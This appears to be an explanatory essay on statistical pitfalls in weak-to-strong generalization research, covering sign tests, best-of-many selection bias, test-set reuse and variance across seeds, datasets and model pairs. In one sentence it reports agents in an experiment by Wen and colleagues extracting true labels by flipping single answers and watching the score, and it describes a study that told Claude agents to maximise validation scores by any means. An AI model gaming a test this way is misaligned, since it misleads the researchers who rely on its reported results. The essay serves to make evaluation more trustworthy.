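The sign test requires independent datasets, and EleutherAI's 21 are not fully independent. They include two versions of SciQ. If the confidence loss won on both and they count as one dataset, it has 15 wins out of 20, which gives a p-value of .021. Several other datasets test similar skills, such as judging sentiment or answering questions about a passage. If the 21 were equivalent to only 12 independent datasets with nine wins, the p-value would be .073. Nobody knows how many independent datasets the 21 are equivalent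 to, but any overlap means the p-value of .013 overstates the evidence.

EleutherAI also tried about ten changes to training, and one of ten useless changes might do well by luck. A standard correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5% for ten. The sign test's p-value isn't below that threshold.

The confidence loss may still have an effect. If the true average gain were a quarter of the spread across datasets, the ratio EleutherAI measured, a t-test on 21 datasets would detect it only about 30% of the time. Getting a p-value below .05 with the same average and spread would take nearly 50 datasets.

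### The best of many attempts

Suppose researchers try 100 methods that have no real effect and measure each one once. If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10 methods, the figure is about 1.5, and with 1,000, about 3.2. Honest researchers can get such a result just by reporting the best score.

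In a hypothetical weak-to-strong search, naive finetuning has a true PGR of 0.40 and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten percentage points. Accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, which is 0.05 in PGR. If the search tries 100 methods that are no better than naive finetuning, the best will on average score about 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, so a paper could report a gain of about 0.13. If the gap were two points, the same variation would be 0.25 in PGR, and the best of these methods would score about 1.03, apparently better than training on true labels.

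Researchers can remove this bias by retraining the winning method with the same settings and new random seeds, then testing it on new questions. The luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over, so its average score in re-tests is 0.40 again. Each re-test is still noisy, and about one in 20 will score above 0.48. Averaging four independent re-tests halves the noise.

The re-test loses this advantage if researchers use it to choose among methods again. Re-testing the ten best methods and reporting the highest new score would bring back a bias of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.08 in PGR.

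Most searches contain some methods that really help. If true gains vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the best of 100 methods will appear about 0.18 better than the average method but will really be only about 0.09 better. In general:

real gain to expect = measured gain × (variance of true gains) / (variance of true gains + variance of noise)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In this example, the search was worth doing because the winner is much better than a method picked at random, although half of its reported lead is luck.

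### Does reusing a test set do much harm?

A researcher who sees each test score before designing the next method can inflate results much faster than one who only picks the best score at the end. This is called adaptive overfitting. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), overfitting is of little concern on the usual test sets of at least ten thousand examples if all the models are designed before anyone sees a test score.

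As an extreme example, suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 questions. The best set will score about 51.6%. But if they reverse every set that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote on each question, the vote will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. The inflation from such an attack can grow with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test questions, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains. Agents in the April experiment by Wen and colleagues learned true labels more directly, by changing a single answer and checking whether PGR rose.

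Tests with more possible answers are harder to overfit, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest to overfit.

Ordinary research seems to do much less damage than the theory allows, although researchers have disagreed about this. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of harm. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout a competition, but their final ranking depends on another part. According to the paper, contestants often overfit significantly to the first part.

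*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores for every submission in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The clear exceptions had unusual test sets. One competition had only 90 public test examples, another used data from only seven people, and a third did not split its data at random.

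Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning directly by training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data.

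Tuning on the test set slightly inflated scores on all five tasks. On one language task and the two image tasks, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs for 20 of 24 combinations of task and model. Tuning without the test set often picked the same settings, so tuning on the test set gained nothing in those runs. This happened in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but in only 13% on a yes-or-no task of recognising paraphrases. The paraphrase task is the closest of the three to most weak-to-strong experiments, and its inflation was the largest relative to the variation between runs.

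Fregonara and colleagues found that model rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. They acknowledge that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one favours the first. That bias applies when researchers try many versions of their own technique against the test set but run naive finetuning only once.

Tuning on separate validation data isn't completely safe either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that in about 40% of tuning runs, further tuning makes the chosen model worse on new data, which is called overtuning.

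One explanation for the mild effects is that successful methods are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using Claude agents on eight tasks, including reward modelling. An agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another model summarised the winning strategy in 32 or 64 tokens, and a new agent received only the summary and the training data. The new agents largely matched the original results. A strategy for training a language model still worked when summarised in 16 tokens but not in 8.

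A gain is probably real if fresh agents can reproduce it from a short summary, because the summary can't hold much information about the quirks of a particular test set. The researchers also provoked overfitting by giving agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Those extra gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries.

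The confidence loss can be described in one sentence, so it would easily fit in a short summary. But the fresh agents trained on the same data and took a test from the same source, so the experiment checks for luck and exploitation of the test. It can't show that a method will work with different data or a different model pair. The Kaggle study can't show this either, because it deliberately left out changes in the type of data.

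An inflation of half a point hardly matters when competing methods differ by ten points, but it matters more in weak-to-strong research, where many of the published gains over naive finetuning are about one point.

### Seeds, datasets and model pairs

A result can change when researchers use a different random seed, dataset or model pair. Repeating an experiment measures only the variation that comes from what the researchers change. Running a hundred seeds on one dataset with one model pair gives a precise estimate of the gain in that setup, but it doesn't show how much the gain varies between datasets or model pairs.

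An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the gain from a technique, in PGR, has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, 0.15 between datasets and 0.10 between model pairs. If these add up independently, the uncertainty of an average gain is:

uncertainty² = 0.10² / pairs + 0.15² / datasets + 0.05² / (pairs × datasets × seeds)

| Model pairs | Datasets | Seeds for each combination | Training runs with the technique | Uncertainty in PGR |
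|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.06 |

All but the first design use 100 training runs, but spreading them across model pairs and datasets cuts the uncertainty to a third of what 100 seeds in one setup give. A researcher would calculate an error bar of 0.05 / √100 = 0.005 from the 100 seeds. That is correct for that one setup, but 36 times too small for the uncertainty in the average over other setups. The formula leaves out the possibility that a particular dataset suits a particular model pair, which would add uncertainty.

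Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the sampling of the data, the model's random starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affect results. Varying more of these sources brought an imperfect estimate closer to the ideal one, while using 51 times less computation than the ideal estimate. Jeon and colleagues found that the type of supervisor can also matter in weak-to-strong training, when they tested the confidence loss on wildlife photos.

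Researchers usually keep these sources apart by averaging all the runs on each dataset, then comparing the two methods using one number per dataset. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial that argues for Bayesian statistics, describes this as the standard approach. In Demšar's terms, the sample size is the number of datasets, however many questions or runs each one has. Counting three seeds on each of 21 datasets as 63 comparisons would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

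The same reasoning applies to model pairs, which the standard tests don't cover. EleutherAI's sample size is one for any claim about other models. Burns and colleagues used supervisors and students of many sizes, but all from the same family, so their pairs are not fully independent.

### What one gain can prove, and what an average can hide

These objections apply mainly to small gains. Burns and colleagues reported that the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at their largest gap between weak and strong models. If the noise were 0.05, as in the invented search, this gain would be 11 standard deviations, far more than luck could produce in any realistic number of attempts. This is therefore strong evidence that a confidence loss can recover much more of a large model's ability than naive finetuning does.

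One good example is enough to show that a gain is possible. A failure with another model pair refutes only the broader claim that the method helps in general.

A method can also work reliably under certain conditions even if its average gain is near zero. Suppose a method lowers PGR by 0.06 for each of seven small students and raises it by 0.42 for a large one. The average change is zero, but the method would still help someone training the large student. Burns and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern with the confidence loss.

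This defence works only if people can identify the right conditions before they know the results. Model size qualifies because researchers know it before training, but "datasets where the loss helps" doesn't, because finding them requires true labels.

Looking for such conditions after an experiment is another form of selection. Suppose researchers split their datasets into two groups in five different ways, for example by length or subject, and test the technique separately in each of the ten groups. If the technique does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group shows a significant gain at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The researchers can check a promising group as they would a promising method, by fixing its definition and testing the technique on new datasets that fit it.
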